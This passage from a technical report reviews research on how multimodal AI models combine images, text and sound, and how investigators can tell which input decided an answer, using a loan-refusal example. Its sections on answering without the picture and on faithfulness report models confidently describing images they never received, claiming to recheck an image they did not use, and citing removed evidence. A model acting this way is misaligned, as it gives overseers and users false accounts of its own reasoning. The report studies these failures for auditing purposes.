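so a correlation of 0.9 gives about 1.2 bits.

Image-only information peaked in the first layers and then declined, while text-only information rose steeply from about layer 19. At the last layer of LLaVA-1.5, about 82 per cent of the total was text-only and 6 per cent was image-only. The result for LLaVA-1.6 was nearly the same. Wu and colleagues conclude that these models translate visual evidence into language more than they fuse the two. They report synergy of under 2 per cent, but their figures for the six tasks give 2.5 to 11 per cent, with an average of about 6 per cent.

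There are other reasons to treat the numbers with care. The researchers say they used the smaller-of-two rule, which must leave either image-only or text-only information at zero, yet they report positive values for both in most tasks. The totals average 22 bits, although choosing among 1,000 equally likely answers takes only about 10 bits. Calculating from correlations can also hide synergy. In the second car example, no two of the photograph, the question and the answer are correlated, so the formula applied directly would find no information. Wu and colleagues advise readers to rely on the trends rather than the absolute values.

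### What "text-only" means here

In this study, text-only information is whatever the vectors at the question positions contain, and by the last layer those positions have had many chances to attend to the image. Suppose that, in the second car example, an attention head copies the colour to the last word of the question, and a later step works out "yes". The question's vectors now contain the answer by themselves, so the decomposition counts the whole bit as text-only and measures zero synergy, even though the model has completely fused the photograph and the question. We would therefore expect low synergy at the last layer if a model has finished fusing its inputs.

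Text-only information can also come from the wording of the question. "Is the car red or blue?" rules out almost every other answer. If the test has 1,000 possible answers, the question supplies about 9 of the 10 bits needed to identify the right one, and the photograph supplies the last. The text-only share of the information could therefore be 90 per cent even if the model depends on the photograph for every answer.

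### Blocking attention to the image

Researchers can use attention knockout to find out where the information came from. They set chosen attention scores to minus infinity, so the softmax gives those connections a weight of zero, and then see how the output changes. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) applied this method, previously used on text-only models, to the transfer of information between modalities.

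Wu and colleagues blocked attention from the question to the image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6. They predicted that image-only information, synergy and the total would rise, and all three did so in two of the six tasks. Text-only information rose by 4 to 10 per cent in three tasks and fell by at most 3.3 per cent in the others, though it should have fallen sharply if it had come from the image through this attention. With this attention blocked in every layer, the question's vectors should contain nothing from the image, yet text-only information still made up 92 per cent of the total for questions about spatial relations. Most of it therefore seems to have come from the wording of the questions or from the estimation method.

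Tests of models' output give better evidence that text positions carry visual information. *What's in the Image?* (2024) tested a model that described pictures. When the researchers blocked the answer's tokens from attending to the image, the model could still draw on the prompt's tokens, which had attended to the image earlier. Its descriptions reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.4 out of 1. When the researchers instead blocked the prompt's tokens from attending to the image, the descriptions failed completely, although the answer's tokens could still attend to the image directly.

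*From Vision to Language* (2026) narrows down which words take in visual information. The models had to choose between a correct and an incorrect description, and the researchers blocked different words in the two options from attending to the image. Blocking nouns consistently had one of the largest effects. In LLaVA-OneVision, the effect was often largest for the words that determined which option was right. Results for questions about time differed partly between English and Italian, so the language of the input may also matter.

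In the loan file, an investigator who looks only at what the final token attended to could therefore miss the payslip, because the amount may have reached the answer through the words of the question.

### Taking the inputs as the sources

Xiu and colleagues avoid the ambiguity about text-only information by defining the sources as the image and text vectors that enter the language model, before the two can mix. They ran each model normally, with noise in place of the image, and with noise in place of the text, then compared the probabilities it gave to the answer options. They tested 26 open models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters.

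Redundant and image-only information were small throughout. Synergy was high on MMBench, a general test of visual reasoning, and on POPE, which tests whether models claim to see things that aren't in the picture. It was lower on a test of medical knowledge, where models relied more on text-only information. On MMBench, models with more synergy were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.75) and lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image (0.81). The InternVL and Qwen families relied more on synergy than Gemma 3 did.

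The multiple-choice format probably accounts for some of this synergy. A photograph can't show whether "red" is option A or option B, so the right letter always depends on both the image and the text. The format can't be the whole explanation, because the medical test used it too.

Both teams studied LLaVA-1.5. Wu and colleagues found that text-only information dominated its last layer, while Xiu and colleagues found a sudden rise in synergy there. The two results are compatible because an answer that needs both inputs, but is stored at a text position, counts as text-only under Wu's definition and as synergy under Xiu's. Xiu's definition serves the bank better because the bank wants to know whether the refusal needed both the payslip and the rule.

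The sudden rise is weaker evidence that fusion happens in the last layer. Xiu and colleagues used the logit lens to read the earlier layers, and they left out two models for which it gave no meaningful predictions. A model may have combined its inputs much earlier, in a form that the lens can't decode.

Xiu and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5 and measured synergy during training. Synergy stayed low in the first stage, which trains only the projector to fit image vectors to the language model. It rose in the second stage, which also trains the language model on questions and instructions about images. Making image vectors compatible with text vectors was evidently not enough for the model to combine them.

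### How long a model needs the image

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, looked for the layers at which models depend on the image. They set the image vectors to zero at one layer at a time in seven open models and measured accuracy on six sets of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply when they did this in the early layers, especially at a few of them, but zeroing made little difference beyond layers 18 to 20. When they had Qwen2.5-VL answer from its intermediate layers, its accuracy was almost zero before layer 18 and rose afterwards.

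The image vectors lose visual detail over a similar range of layers. Liu and colleagues tested the value vectors in LLaVA-OneVision and found that the information needed to outline objects built up until layers 14 and 15, then fell steeply. The information needed to match corresponding points in two images improved over layers 7 to 10, then declined.

Both results are consistent with the decline in image-only information that Wu and colleagues measured. These models seem to use the image vectors mostly in the first half to two-thirds of their layers, while later layers rely mainly on information already transferred to the text positions. Zeroing the image vectors shows when a model no longer depends on them, but not whether it has combined the visual facts with the question or only copied them.

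The evidence about late layers conflicts. In LLaVA-1.5 and three other models, Song and colleagues found that accuracy dropped again when they zeroed the image vectors at a deep layer, such as layer 29. They call this a "review" and compare it to a person glancing back at a picture before answering. The Qwen models didn't show this later drop. But Liu and colleagues raised LLaVA-OneVision's score on POPE from 78.1 to 81.2 by blocking attention in its last ten layers to image keys that hardly varied from one picture to another. The findings could both be right, since they come from different models and Liu and colleagues blocked only some of the image positions.

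The apparent review of the image at layer 29 could also be a side effect of zeroing the image vectors. If the zeros carry over into later layers, a model that loses the image at layer 25 still lacks it at layer 29, so zeroing at layer 25 should do at least as much harm. A drop in performance only at layer 29 would then suggest that the zeros disrupt that particular layer. The drop would be better evidence of a review if the researchers restored the vectors after zeroing them at each layer. Attention patterns in LLaVA-1.5 also change at layer 29, but that doesn't show that the model reviews the image.

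Attention maps do little to settle this. Song and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 what type of plane a photograph showed, when the clue was a logo on the aircraft. Attention to the logo grew until about layer 20, but attention to irrelevant patches on the tail stayed high in every layer. They found the same pattern in 1,000 examples whose relevant regions they had marked by hand. The change in attention between an early layer and the last one was more useful. LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy rose from 56.3 to 59.2 per cent when they cropped the regions where attention had changed most and gave the model those crops along with the original image.

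### Units shared by pictures and words

Studies of layers show roughly where a model takes in the image, but not which facts it combines. To identify those facts, researchers need units they can interpret, such as the transcoder features in attribution graphs.

Sparse autoencoders are one way to find such units, and researchers have trained them on image encoders and on models that take both images and text. But image vectors and text vectors tend to lie in separate regions of the space, a separation called the modality gap. An autoencoder may therefore learn one feature for dogs in pictures and another for the word "dog". An investigator who switches off the first could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need the concept. VL-SAE, a recent method, is designed to avoid this by learning one set of concepts for both images and text.

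Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, use local clusters instead of a shared set of features. Their method, LENS, describes a vector x in cluster k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the centre of the cluster, the columns of Wₖ are the main directions in which its members vary, z gives the position of x along those directions, and ε is noise. At each layer they studied, the researchers fitted 8,192 clusters, with ten directions each, to vectors from captioned images. An image has about ten times as many tokens as its caption, so they sampled equal numbers of image and caption tokens to stop images from dominating.

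They call a cluster mixed if neither modality supplies at least 80 per cent of its members. The number of mixed clusters changed with depth in different ways in the two models they studied:

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (layers 8, 16, 29) | 0 | 55 | 472 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (layers 9, 18, 27) | 464 | 61 | 128 |

Qwen3-VL's share of mixed clusters peaks early, which is consistent with the model feeding image features into several of its early layers. Even at the peaks, fewer than 6 per cent of the clusters were mixed.

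A mixed cluster shows that the model represents pictures and words about the same thing in similar ways. This is closer to redundancy than to synergy. The model could compare the payslip with the income rule entirely at text positions, without using a mixed cluster. That may be why LLaVA-1.5 has only 55 mixed clusters at layer 16, although the zeroing experiments suggest that it has taken in most of the image by then.

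To test whether the clusters affect what a model writes, Kachko and colleagues moved its vectors towards a cluster's centre:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμₖ

They scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for relevance to the cluster's concept and for fluency. At layer 8 of LLaVA-1.5, which had no mixed clusters, moving the image positions towards image-dominated clusters scored 1.31, compared with 0.23 for VL-SAE. Moving them towards text-dominated clusters scored 1.24, so the later layers could use a concept at an image position even when the model normally represented it at text positions.

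These scores use the best value of α for each cluster, up to 0.8, where four-fifths of the new vector comes from the cluster's centre. The experiment shows that a centre can make the model write about a concept, but not that the model relied on that cluster for any ordinary answer. People rated the outputs slightly higher when LLaVA-1.5 was simply asked to write about the concept than when LENS was used.

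### Labelling a patch

Units that cover images are harder to label than units that cover only text. A person can usually read a text token, but an image patch may contain half a digit or a piece of blank margin. The vision encoder also mixes information between patches, so the vector for a blank corner of the payslip may hold information about the whole page. A researcher who looks only at that corner could be looking at the wrong evidence.

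A label for a mixed unit has to fit both pictures and text. For each cluster, LENS takes the 25 vectors that fit it best and shows another model the matching pieces of images and snippets of text. That model writes one description for the cluster. It described the theme of one cluster in LLaVA-1.5 as space exploration and launch activities. The text snippets mentioned a rocket, but they also included "tennis player launches his" and "pop artist launches her". The cluster may therefore respond partly to the word "launches" in any sense. The label doesn't reflect this, and the pictures alone wouldn't have revealed it.

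Scanned documents add another complication because they are pictures of text. Kachko and colleagues tried to match a photograph of an object with a picture of its written name, chosen from 1,000 candidates. They succeeded 14.9 per cent of the time using Qwen3-VL's vectors at layer 27, and 48.6 per cent using LENS coordinates. With LLaVA-1.5, they succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. An investigator who finds an "income" feature in typed text should therefore check that it also responds to the word on a scanned payslip.

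### Models trained on both from the start

Most of the models in these studies join a vision encoder to a language model that already existed. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, examined two that developers had trained from scratch on text and images together, Chameleon and Emu3, both of which can also generate images. In all the models they compared, a special marker token follows the image. The researchers blocked the text from attending either to this marker or to the image tokens before it. The table gives scores for answering questions and then for writing captions, which use different scales:

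| Model | Nothing blocked | Marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon 7B | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.25 / 0.04 | 0.40 / 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.42 / 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.80 / 0.98 | 0.80 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.01 |

In Chameleon, most of the visual information reached the text through this one token. Emu3 also depended on it for captions, but blocking the image tokens instead hurt its answers to questions slightly more. LLaVA-OneVision hardly used this token. Its score of 0.00 with the image tokens blocked suggests that blocking them did more than hide the picture, since a model that guessed blindly would get some questions right.

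The researchers also replaced the marker's vector with one from a picture of a different animal. Chameleon then assigned the new animal a higher probability than the original in about 90 per cent of cases, while the same change had no measurable effect on LLaVA-OneVision.

A narrow gate makes it easy to find where visual information enters the text, but hard to find which part of the picture it came from. A trace from the loan refusal would lead back to the marker, but the investigator would still have to work out which patches the marker had drawn on and what it had taken from each. Attention could also mislead the investigator. In Chameleon's middle and final layers, the last image token received 66 to 86 per cent of the text's attention to the image, though its vector revealed almost nothing about what the image showed.

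Results from encoder-and-projector models therefore don't automatically apply to natively multimodal ones, and the narrow gate may not apply to the native models of 2026 either. Serra and colleagues attribute the gate to a combination of training from scratch on both modalities, generating images as well as text, and using image tokens that capture local detail instead of general meaning. Two other models in the study, which could generate images but were built on existing language models, had no such gate. The gate also largely disappeared when the researchers trained a native model further with the marker blocked. The label "natively multimodal" doesn't specify whether a model generates images or which kind of image tokens it uses. Outsiders could run these tests on the Gemma 4 model that has no encoders, but not on closed models.

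### Sound and video

These experiments mostly used still images, and Serra and colleagues leave other modalities to later work. Liu and colleagues included a video test that used the vectors for image patches to track an object from frame to frame. The best vectors inside LLaVA-OneVision scored 65.8, while the vectors the language model received scored 57.4. The language model's layers thus refined information about video frames as well as single images, but tracking an object is much simpler than combining information about events over time.

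Measurements designed for images could give misleading results on audio. If the audio comes after the text, as Google DeepMind advises for Gemma 4, a method that labels information as text or audio by the position where it appears would count some of the question's content as audio.

Video can also contain synergy within a single modality. To tell whether a door is opening or closing, a model needs at least two frames, because a single frame could come from either event. A decomposition with one visual source and one text source would count this synergy between frames as image-only information. Researchers could treat each frame or modality as a separate source, but the number of terms grows from 4 for two sources to 18 for three and 166 for four.

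## Telling which modality decided an answer

The bank can't tell whether an image affected a particular decision just from knowing the layers at which the model takes it in. Suppose the model refuses a loan although the scanned payslip shows 2,900 euros, above the 2,000 that the rule requires. The model may have made no use of the scan and refused because the letters in the file resemble those of rejected applicants. It may have read the scan correctly but followed a letter that wrongly gives the income as 1,900. Or it may have read both the payslip and the rule correctly but failed to combine them. The refusal looks the same in all three cases, and a sharper scan wouldn't prevent it.

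### Answering without the picture

Models can answer questions about images they were never shown. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60 per cent of the time. With extra instructions common in evaluations, most of them did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time. If a scan of a payslip fails to upload, a bank using such a model may still get a description of it.

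The researchers also ran four models on six standard tests, two of them about video, with and without the images. Without images, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. This ratio doesn't account for lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a test covering 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 got 48 per cent right without images and 76 per cent with them, a ratio of 0.63. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, and subtracting that from both figures lowers the ratio to 0.45. Asadi and colleagues also report that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them, but by their own counts, Gemini 3 Pro got 32 per cent right without images on MicroVQA, a microscopy test, and gained nearly 37 points with them.

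The wording of a question can reveal a lot about its answer. Researchers trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent.

A model that can answer a question without an image may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each response with the response to the same question without the image. It treats a match only as a proxy for ignoring the image, because the image and the text may lead to the same answer, and the output alone can't show whether the model used the image.

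Better evidence comes from questions that the text doesn't answer. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images. On the 240 microscopy questions that remained, GPT-5.1's accuracy was 15.4 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent on the full test and 20 per cent for random guessing. A model that repeats its text-only answers gets all of these wrong, so GPT-5.1 may often have repeated its text-only answers even when it had the image. The remaining questions may also be harder than those removed.

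These tests don't include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Neon. Outsiders could run them on those models, because withholding an image requires no special access.

### One confident modality against the others

Emotion recognition provides clear cases of conflict, because a person's words, voice and face can disagree. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When One Modality Sabotages the Others*, define modality sabotage as a confident error from one modality that overrides the other evidence. They asked a language model for separate judgements of a video clip based on its words, its sound and its picture, and for a fourth based on all three. Each judgement m assigns a confidence Sₘ(y) of up to 100 to each emotion y it proposes. The fused answer is the emotion with the highest total:

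s(y) = Σₘ Sₘ(y)

Suppose the words add 60 to the score for sadness, the picture adds 50 to sadness, the sound adds 90 to anger, and the joint judgement adds 40 to anger. Anger wins by 130 to 110. Without the sound, sadness would win by 110 to 40.

The researchers call it potential sabotage when a modality puts at least 70 per cent of its confidence on a wrong emotion, and successful sabotage when the fused answer is that same emotion. Successful sabotage doesn't prove that the modality caused the error, because several modalities may support the same mistake. The researchers therefore concentrate on potential sabotage, as an upper bound.

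The researchers tested GPT-5-nano and GPT-4o-mini on three collections of clips. With GPT-5-nano, sound was the main source of errors, and words contributed most to correct answers. Its fused answer was right for only 29 to 36 per cent of clips, though the right emotion was among its top five for 76 to 97 per cent. The model's ratings of its own data were a poor guide to which source was unreliable: when the researchers also weighted each judgement by the model's rating of the data behind it, accuracy didn't improve, and on one collection it fell by 8 points.

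Other programs turned the sound and the picture into written descriptions, so GPT-5-nano never received the originals. The researchers' formula combined the judgements. The study can therefore show which descriptions were misleading, but not how a multimodal model internally resolves conflicting inputs.

*EmoRouter* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen3-Omni-30B, an open model that takes sound and video directly. The EmoRouter system gives the model the words first, and adds sound and then video only if the model is still unsure. In one example, the line "Oh, my baby!" made the model almost certain of joy, so the system stopped. With the video, which shows the speaker crying, the model's answer became sadness, matching the dataset's label. In the other, the model confidently answered "sad" once it had the sound, then changed to "happy" when the video showed the speaker smiling. The model's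 confidence thus didn't show whether the next modality would change its answer. The paper also cautions that agreement with a label doesn't establish which cue reflects the speaker's true emotion.

### Facts that the model reads but doesn't combine

*Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses very simple facts to separate perception from integration. The model receives a fact such as "Bob is curious" and a written rule such as "Curious people are purple", and must pick the right conclusion from four options. The fact can be a typed sentence, synthetic speech or a small diagram. The researchers spread facts over these modalities in six ways and ran 1,000 problems per condition on four open models with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy for five of these six arrangements, and the difference from giving the relevant facts as text alone.

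| How the facts are spread | Accuracy (%) | Difference from text alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same fact in every modality | 90.7 | about −6 |
| A different sufficient fact in each | 98.7 | +1.7 |
| A chain of facts, with the last one in text | 83.2 | −12.8 |
| One useful fact, with distractions elsewhere | 70.3 | −24.2 |
| Three facts, all needed, one in each | 52.0 | −42.6 |

The last row is the best evidence that integration is a separate problem from perception. When all three facts came in the same modality, the models averaged 73.2 per cent with diagrams, 82.4 with speech and 94.6 with text. If weak perception were the only problem, the models should score between the worst and best of these on a mixture. For a rough estimate, we can take the cube root of each score as the chance of handling one fact correctly in that modality, then multiply the three chances. This gives about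 83 per cent, far above the 52 the models actually scored on the mixture.

The models behind the average differed widely. Phi-4 scored 79.1 per cent on the mixture, almost the same as its 80.0 with diagrams alone, while Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 87.5 to 49.9.

In a separate test, models recognised the individual facts almost perfectly. When they were told to list all the facts first and reason in a second step, their accuracy on problems with one useful fact rose substantially. But listing the facts turns the diagram and the speech into text, which these models handle best, so the two-step method avoids part of the problem of combining modalities without solving it.

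Wang and colleagues also found a problem in how the models weight modalities. They spread attention more evenly in the first four layers of Qwen2.5-Omni by raising the softmax temperature, and accuracy improved. Doing the same in later layers had little effect. They conclude that the main barrier is integration rather than perception. The evidence is good for these four models and clean diagrams, but a crumpled payslip is much harder to read than a diagram, and larger models may combine facts better.

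### Blanking, swapping and conflict

Researchers have three basic ways to test a modality's effect on an answer. Blanking the image shows how well the model does without it. Swapping it for another valid image shows whether the answer depends on the image's content. Making the image contradict the text shows which one the model follows.

The effect of blanking an image depends on whether the model is told about it. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without this prompt in 23 of 30 subjects and lower in five. The researchers suggest that a model told to guess reasons more conservatively, while one that isn't told also exploits hidden patterns in the questions. Telling the model to guess can therefore make a test underestimate how much the text reveals about the answer.

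Swapping one payslip for another keeps the input complete. If the bank tries many different payslips and the decision never changes, the model probably isn't using the figure on them, or it gets the figure from another document.

A conflict test measures which modality a model prefers, not how well it reads each one. In its sixth condition, *Compose and Fuse* gave Baichuan-Omni problems in which text, speech and diagram each led to a different answer. The model followed the diagram in 49.0 per cent of cases and the text in 33.7 per cent. But when all the facts in a problem came in one modality, and most of them were distractions, it scored 60.2 per cent with diagrams and 94.8 per cent with text. A model can therefore prefer the modality it reads worst. The modality it follows in an artificial conflict also may not be the one that most influences its answer when the modalities agree.

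### Similar shares, different computations

A modality contribution score reduces such results to one number per modality. With two modalities, the Shapley value introduced earlier is the average of two gains: the gain from adding a modality to nothing and the gain from adding it to the other one. If v is accuracy, the share for text is

φ_text = ½[v(text) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(image)]

The interaction is what the two achieve together beyond the sum of their separate gains:

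interaction = v(both) − v(text) − v(image) + v(neither)

Suppose a model gets 25 per cent of four-option questions right with neither input. In the first case, it gets 60 per cent with text alone, 55 with the image alone and 90 with both. The text's share is ½(60 − 25) + ½(90 − 55) = 35 points and the image's is 30. The interaction is 90 − 60 − 55 + 25 = 0, so the gains add up. In the second case, it gets 30 per cent with either input alone and 90 with both. In a third case, either input alone is enough.

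| | Text alone | Image alone | Both | Text share | Image share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case one: gains add up | 60 | 55 | 90 | 35 | 30 | 0 |
| Case two: both needed | 30 | 30 | 90 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 55 |
| Case three: either is enough | 90 | 90 | 90 | 32.5 | 32.5 | −65 |

The shares are nearly the same in all three cases, but removing the image lowers accuracy by 30 points in case one, 60 in case two and not at all in case three. As with passages of text, the shares alone don't predict these effects. A contribution score should therefore come with the four accuracies, or at least the interaction.

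An interaction of zero can also be misleading because accuracy is averaged over questions. If half the questions need both inputs and either input alone is enough for the other half, the positive and negative interactions cancel.

MM-SHAP, which Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank introduced in 2022, was an early score of this kind. It calculates a Shapley value φ for every text token and image patch, ignores the signs and reports the part of the total that belongs to text:

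text share = Σ_text |φ| / (Σ_text |φ| + Σ_image |φ|)

If three text tokens have values of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1 and two image patches have 0.3 each, the text share is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6), or 40 per cent. The score depends on the model's output, not the correct answer, so it can show what a model relied on even when the model was wrong. But because the score uses absolute values, a token that pushed against the answer counts the same as one that supported it, and a single percentage can't distinguish the three cases in the table.

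### Whether a written observation comes from the picture

When a model's reasoning mentions a payslip showing 1,900 euros, the figure may come from the scanned image, a typed letter or the model's own earlier text. Researchers can investigate this by altering the image.

Models that reason at length often write that they will check the image again. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about one image, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and then replaced the image with a similar one with a different answer. They used 800 image pairs and 15 open models. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B answered 88.8 per cent of questions correctly when it saw only the new image, but 34.1 per cent after the swap. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell by 48.3 points in the reasoning version and 17.9 points in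 the ordinary version.

The models could process the new image. When a separate user message asked for a fresh look, Qwen3-VL-235B recovered to 85.4 per cent, and a user's request raised attention to the image much more than the inserted sentence did. After the swap, the models were evidently working mostly from what they had already written, much as the counting models no longer needed the original records once they had listed them. Relying on earlier text is reasonable in ordinary use, because images don't normally change halfway through, but it makes a sentence about checking the image poor evidence that the model checked it. Shi and colleagues left out closed models, which don't allow this kind of intervention.

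*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) asks whether explanations mention the objects that affect an answer. The researchers built about 5,300 test items from some 3,400 images. For each item they used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, and compared the probabilities that eight open models gave to the possible answers before and after:

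shift = ½ Σ |p_before − p_after|

If the probabilities of three answers change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the shift is 0.3. Faithful explanations should mention an object more often when removing it causes a larger shift. The correlation between how often the explanations mentioned an object and the size of the shift was weak. It averaged 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other when the models reasoned before answering, and 0.30 and 0.26 when they answered first and explained afterwards.

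Surprisingly, explanations written after the answer did better, though noise may account for part of the difference. As a control, the researchers had the editor redraw the pictures for 500 items without removing anything. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned first, redrawing alone changed 8.0 per cent of its answers, compared with 13.8 per cent when an object was removed. When it answered first, the figures were 3.6 and 9.4 per cent. Random shifts lower a correlation whether or not the explanations are faithful, and they were larger when the model reasoned first.

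A simpler score from the same study can make a model look better than it is. It counts a failure only if removing an object changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention that object. If removals change 10 per cent of answers, a model whose explanations never mention an object still scores 0.90. The models averaged between 0.90 and 0.95.

*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's own explanation to decide what to change in an image. In one example, a model identified a racket, citing its strings. After the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited strings. To pass a test, a model's answer and new explanation both had to fit the edited picture. Across 300 images and questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 60 per cent of the tests and Gemma 3 27B passed 44 per cent. Answers fitted more often than explanations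 did, so models sometimes corrected the answer while still citing evidence that had been removed.

The answer doesn't always have to change when a cited feature is removed, as long as the model stops citing that feature. For example, a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still recognise it without the headlights. Automatic scoring matched the verdict of two human judges in 83 of the 88 cases where the judges agreed with each other. But the scores also depend on which model picks the cited features and scores the results. Gemini's score fell from 0.60 to 0.54 when GPT-5.2 replaced Qwen3 in that role.

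A failure is hard to interpret, however, because the model may have misdescribed its reasons the first time, or described them correctly and then failed to notice the edit. Ding and colleagues treat a failure as evidence of a mismatch between the explanation and the picture, and a pass as showing only that the test found no problem.

### Illustrated documents and video

In a long illustrated document, an investigator has to find the evidence as well as determine its modality. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) presents a method that takes a question and an answer and looks for the passage, the figure or the combination that supports the answer. It relies on retrieval heads, which copy from distant parts of the input. The researchers used Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model with 1,536 heads, and 90 practice questions whose evidence they knew. The method has three steps:

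1. Run the model on each practice document, then again with the evidence replaced by text or an image of the same size from elsewhere. Score each head by how much less attention it pays to that place after the replacement, and mark down heads that spread their attention evenly.
2. Keep the highest-scoring heads, and choose one threshold for text and one for images that work best on the practice questions.
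3. For a new question and answer, run the model once. Average the chosen heads' attention over each image and each short stretch of text, and report whatever exceeds its threshold. If nothing does, report the highest-scoring item.

The 20 best heads for text and the 20 best for images shared 11 heads, but the top four of each shared only one. Someone who used only the best text heads could easily miss the figures.

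The table gives F1 scores on 608 test questions, grouped by where the evidence was. Retrieval here means a search that first narrows the document to five passages and five images.

| Method | Text | Image | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, asked to cite its evidence | 0.485 | 0.617 | 0.493 |
| *MULTATTNATTRIB*, whole document | 0.596 | 0.776 | 0.582 |
| *MULTATTNATTRIB*, with retrieval | 0.665 | 0.786 | 0.601 |
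| GPT-5.4, with retrieval and image captions | 0.888 | 0.759 | 0.663 |

The method clearly beats asking the same model for citations and is about seven times faster, taking 2.2 seconds per answer. GPT-5.4 is better on text and on combined evidence, though combined evidence remains hard for every method. With the same retrieval and captions, GPT-5.4 led Qwen by 32 points on text and by 10 on combined evidence.

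The 20 documents in the collection are not very long, averaging about 4,500 words and 13 images each. By Google's ratio, the text of an average document takes up 5,600 to 7,400 tokens, under 1 per cent of a million-token window. The documents also contain near-duplicate images, and the method can lose points for choosing the wrong copy.

More importantly, the method finds items that support the answer, which may not be the items that caused it. The researchers supply the answer, and they choose heads by how their attention changes, not by whether they affect what the model writes. The method always reports at least one item, so it would point to a figure even if the model had answered from patterns learned in training rather than from the file. The bank could use the method to shortlist passages and figures, then remove them to see whether the answer changes. In a file with 300 passages and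 40 figures, shortlisting three of each would cut the number of passage-figure pairs to test from 12,000 to nine.

Video needs further precautions. Investigators have to remove whole stretches rather than single frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and removing one may not change the answer even if the model relied on that moment. They also need to test sound and picture separately and together, because the narration may describe what is on screen. Asadi and colleagues gave models at most 50 frames per video. For an hour of video, that is at most one frame every 72 seconds, so an investigator should first check whether the decisive event appears in any of them. MuRGAt, another 2026 project, studies attribution to moments in video and audio, but *MULTATTNATTRIB* describes its methods as based on citations that models generate, which have the same weaknesses as other written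 citations.

### When neither modality decides alone

One could object that it is a mistake to ask which modality decided an answer when the model computes the answer from both together, because neither decides it alone. For example, when the model compares the payslip with the income rule, changing either number can reverse the decision. Giving each modality half the credit would not describe the effect of either change.

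The objection is right about such cases, but some questions about modalities are still meaningful. The bank can ask whether any change to the payslip would alter the decision while the text stays the same. If none would, and no other document repeats the income, the model neglected the payslip. If the decision is wrong only when a mistaken letter is in the file, the letter overrode the payslip. The bank can test both claims by changing the file, and both can be true or false however the model combines its inputs.

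The division into modalities also depends partly on file format. If the bank scans the income rule instead of typing it, the rule becomes an image, and the image's share of the credit for the answer goes up even if the model compares the same two numbers. The bank would usually learn more by testing the facts rather than the modalities, checking how the answer changes when the income changes, when the requirement changes, and when both change together.

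## Why disclosure documents and rights to explanation fit these systems poorly

The loan applicant can't swap payslips in the bank's file and run the model again, so she has to rely on what the bank and the model's developer disclose. Transparency measures are the documents, disclosure duties and rights that are meant to let outsiders like her understand how a system works or why it decided as it did. Researchers and legislators designed many of them for narrower systems, such as models that score an application form or classify a picture. When a model reads a 300-page file, there is less that anyone can truthfully disclose about its decision.

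### What the measures require

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents that developers publish with their models. A model card states what the model is for and how accurate it was in tests, with separate figures for different groups of people. System cards, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their new models, are longer and also cover the product's safeguards and the safety tests done before release. Both kinds describe how a system behaves in general and aren't meant to explain individual decisions.

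The EU's AI Act requires a similar document for high-risk systems, which include many systems used to decide on jobs, credit and public benefits. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires developers to write instructions for use that include the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests, any foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy and, where appropriate, specifications for the input data. These instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, such as the bank, not to the applicant.

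The applicant has a separate right to an explanation from the bank or authority that made the decision. Under the Act (European Commission, *Article 86*), that organisation must clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but it doesn't apply where other EU law already grants the same right. Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive has its own right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, also expects the right's practical effect to be limited, partly because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contains an equivalent right.

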